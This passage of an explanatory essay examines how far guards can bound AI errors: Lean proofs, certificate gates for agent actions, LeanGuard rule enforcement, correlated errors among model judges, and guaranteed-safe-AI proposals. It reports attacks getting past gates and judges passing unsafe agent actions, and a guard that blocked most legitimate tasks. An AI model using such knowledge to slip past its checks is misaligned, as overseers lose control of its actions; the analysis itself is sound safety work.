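Measuring translation accuracy directly requires correct reference translations, which are scarce. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports removing 48% of the data from existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the two most strictly filtered sets, its system translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences correctly. Not every mistranslation leads to a wrong approval, but a 3.6% translation error rate is too high to ignore in a guard meant to support a bound of one in 1,000.

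This kind of guard is poorly suited to clinical summaries. The same few rules decide refunds for thousands of customers, so it is worth paying experts to correct the translation of those rules into logic. A summary mostly states facts about one patient, so a language model would have to translate each new record as well as the summary, and nobody would check either translation.

### Outputs that are already formal

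A model can avoid this translation by writing its output in a formal language such as Lean, in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer checks step by step. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking of their own work.

If a model writes an invalid step in a Lean proof, Lean rejects the proof, so nobody has to estimate how often the model is wrong or read every line it wrote. The remaining risk is that the theorem could be stated incorrectly or the checker could have a bug.

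People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. This is usually manageable because the statement is much shorter than the proof, but the definitions it depends on also have to be right. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that relies on the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies the proof, is small enough that experts can examine it closely and others can write independent replacements. People must also confirm that the proof adds no unwarranted axioms and contains no "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step that Lean accepts with a warning.

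Choosing the right statement to prove is harder for software. A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it would not cover larger inputs or wrong results that cause no memory error.

Translation errors return when the original program or specification is not written in the checker's language. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system in which language models restate ordinary programs so that a proof tool can check them. The system abstains when it cannot support a verdict with a proof. Its verdicts were right 92% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that judged the programs directly. That is a clear improvement, but far from the near-certainty of a Lean proof about a statement that people have already checked.

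### Adding up the ways a guard can fail

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending an email or making a payment. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, bound the chance that an unsupported claim by an agent leads to an action that the agent's rules should have stopped. In their design, each type of action has a list of conditions. For a payment, these might be that the user asked for it, the recipient is on an approved list and the amount matches the invoice. Separate programs, such as text recognition software, examine the screen or document and issue a certificate for each condition they can confirm. A simple gate allows the action only if every condition has a certificate, regardless of what the model claims.

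An unsupported claim can then get an action approved in only three ways, so

P(wrong approval) ≤ δ<sub>schema</sub> + δ<sub>impl</sub> + Σ ε<sub>p</sub>

- δ<sub>schema</sub> is the chance that the list omits a condition that matters.
- δ<sub>impl</sub> is the chance that the action bypasses the gate.
- ε<sub>p</sub> is the chance of a false certificate for condition p. The sum covers only the conditions that lack real support.

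Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a missing condition is 0.1%, the chance of a bypass is 0.05%, and the chance of each false certificate is 0.2%. If the agent proposes a payment with both the wrong recipient and the wrong amount, the false acceptance rate is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + (2 × 0.2) = 0.55%. Multiplying this by how often the agent proposes such a payment gives the limit on the rate of wrong payments of this kind.

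Adding the chances of failure, as in the cautious calculation for the cyberattack safety case, gives a bound that holds even if the failures are not independent. The bound assumes that the gate is the only route to an action and that each number is a true upper limit. The second assumption is hard to defend because attackers will look for inputs that fool a certifying program. If two programs had to confirm the same condition, developers could multiply their error rates, but only if the errors were independent. Someone who controls a web page can alter both its code and its appearance, so a program that checks the code and one that checks the appearance could both be fooled by the same attacker.

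Zhang and colleagues tried to measure these terms. Before they strengthened the certifying programs, 15% of their test attacks got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did, which puts the upper limit on the attacks' success rate at 0.22%. But the fixes targeted those kinds of attack, so the limit may not apply to a new kind. The lists of conditions were a bigger weakness. Automatically drafted lists contained only 46% of the necessary conditions. Repairs and expert review raised this to 100% for 12 tools. Even if those 12 were a random sample, up to 22% of other tools could have an incomplete list, at 95% confidence.

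A related design, *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), uses Lean for the gate itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for customer service agents at a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. One rule requires a customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. The agent's requests to its tools are already structured data, so no model has to translate them. Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate allows a request only if it satisfies the formal rules. The guarantee holds only if the data about the customer and the order are accurate, every consequential request passes through the gate, and the rules match what the company intended.

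In tests with five models, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden requests that changed data, and guarded agents made none. But when a model judge compared the agents' actions with the full written policies, it flagged 9.7% of unguarded conversations and 5.6% of guarded ones. Some of those flags may be mistakes, but the formal rules cover only part of each policy, so guarded agents could still violate the written policies at a substantial rate without breaking a formal rule.

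Enforcement reduced task success only slightly in these tests, from 72.7% to 68.9%. The reduction was much larger in a second set of tests, where attackers tried to manipulate agents that had permission only to read data. The guard, which in this second set also told the agent why it had refused a request, reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing something.

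### When one model checks another

Many outputs have no formal check, so developers often use a second language model to check them. If two models independently erred on 5% of answers each, both would err on one answer in 400. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment gives reason to doubt the assumption of independence. More than one of their 27 versions of a program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

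Language models also share errors. In the tests by An and colleagues, a single Claude judge approved 35 of the 558 wrong answers. If three such judges erred independently, we would expect them to all approve the same wrong answer less than once in the 558, but a unanimous panel of three did so 30 times. Requiring agreement between translations helped more, reducing wrong approvals from 27 to ten, but we would again expect fewer than one if the errors were independent. In the park example, both Claude models dismissed the use of credit for the same reason, that a smaller discount must cost more.

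Models from different developers may share fewer errors, as Tan and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen. A checker that shares a tenth of the first model's errors, and so accepts them, can cut a 5% error rate to 0.5%.

A checker's false acceptance rate also varies widely with the task, so a rate measured in one use is a poor guide to the rate in another. In the tests for *Neuro-Formal Verification*, a model judge accepted two of 103 incorrect programs but rejected 56 of 103 correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge of agents under attack, five versions of the judge let through 79% to 99% of the unsafe actions.

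Bloomfield and Rushby think developers can gain modest confidence that two systems fail independently, but cannot feasibly validate it to the standard that strong assurance requires. They want AI checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. Even a modest claim takes a lot of evidence. Suppose a model errs on 5% of answers, and its developers want to show that the checker accepts at most 1% of those errors. They need 299 real errors, all of which the checker blocks, and they have to label about 6,000 answers to find that many. This bounds undetected errors at one in 2,000 answers. Testing the model and checker together on 6,000 answers would support the same bound without a separate claim about the checker.

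### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the proof cannot rule out harm, it could instead bound the probability of harm. LeanGuard resembles a small version of this framework in which the world is a company's database.

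Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative because nobody yet understands AI components well enough. The world model is also a problem. A database records whether an order belongs to a customer, but a self-driving car has to work out what is around it, usually with a neural network, and nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a fatal 2018 accident in Arizona to show what can go wrong. An Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never established where she was heading. Even a correct proof that the car would brake for anyone it predicted to be in its path would not have prevented her death.

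A guarantee of this kind therefore needs separate evidence that the world model is accurate, and any doubt about its accuracy weakens the guarantee. Under the conservative rule of Bishop and colleagues, 99% confidence in the world model can't support an upper bound below 1% on the chance of failure, however small the failure probability in the proof.
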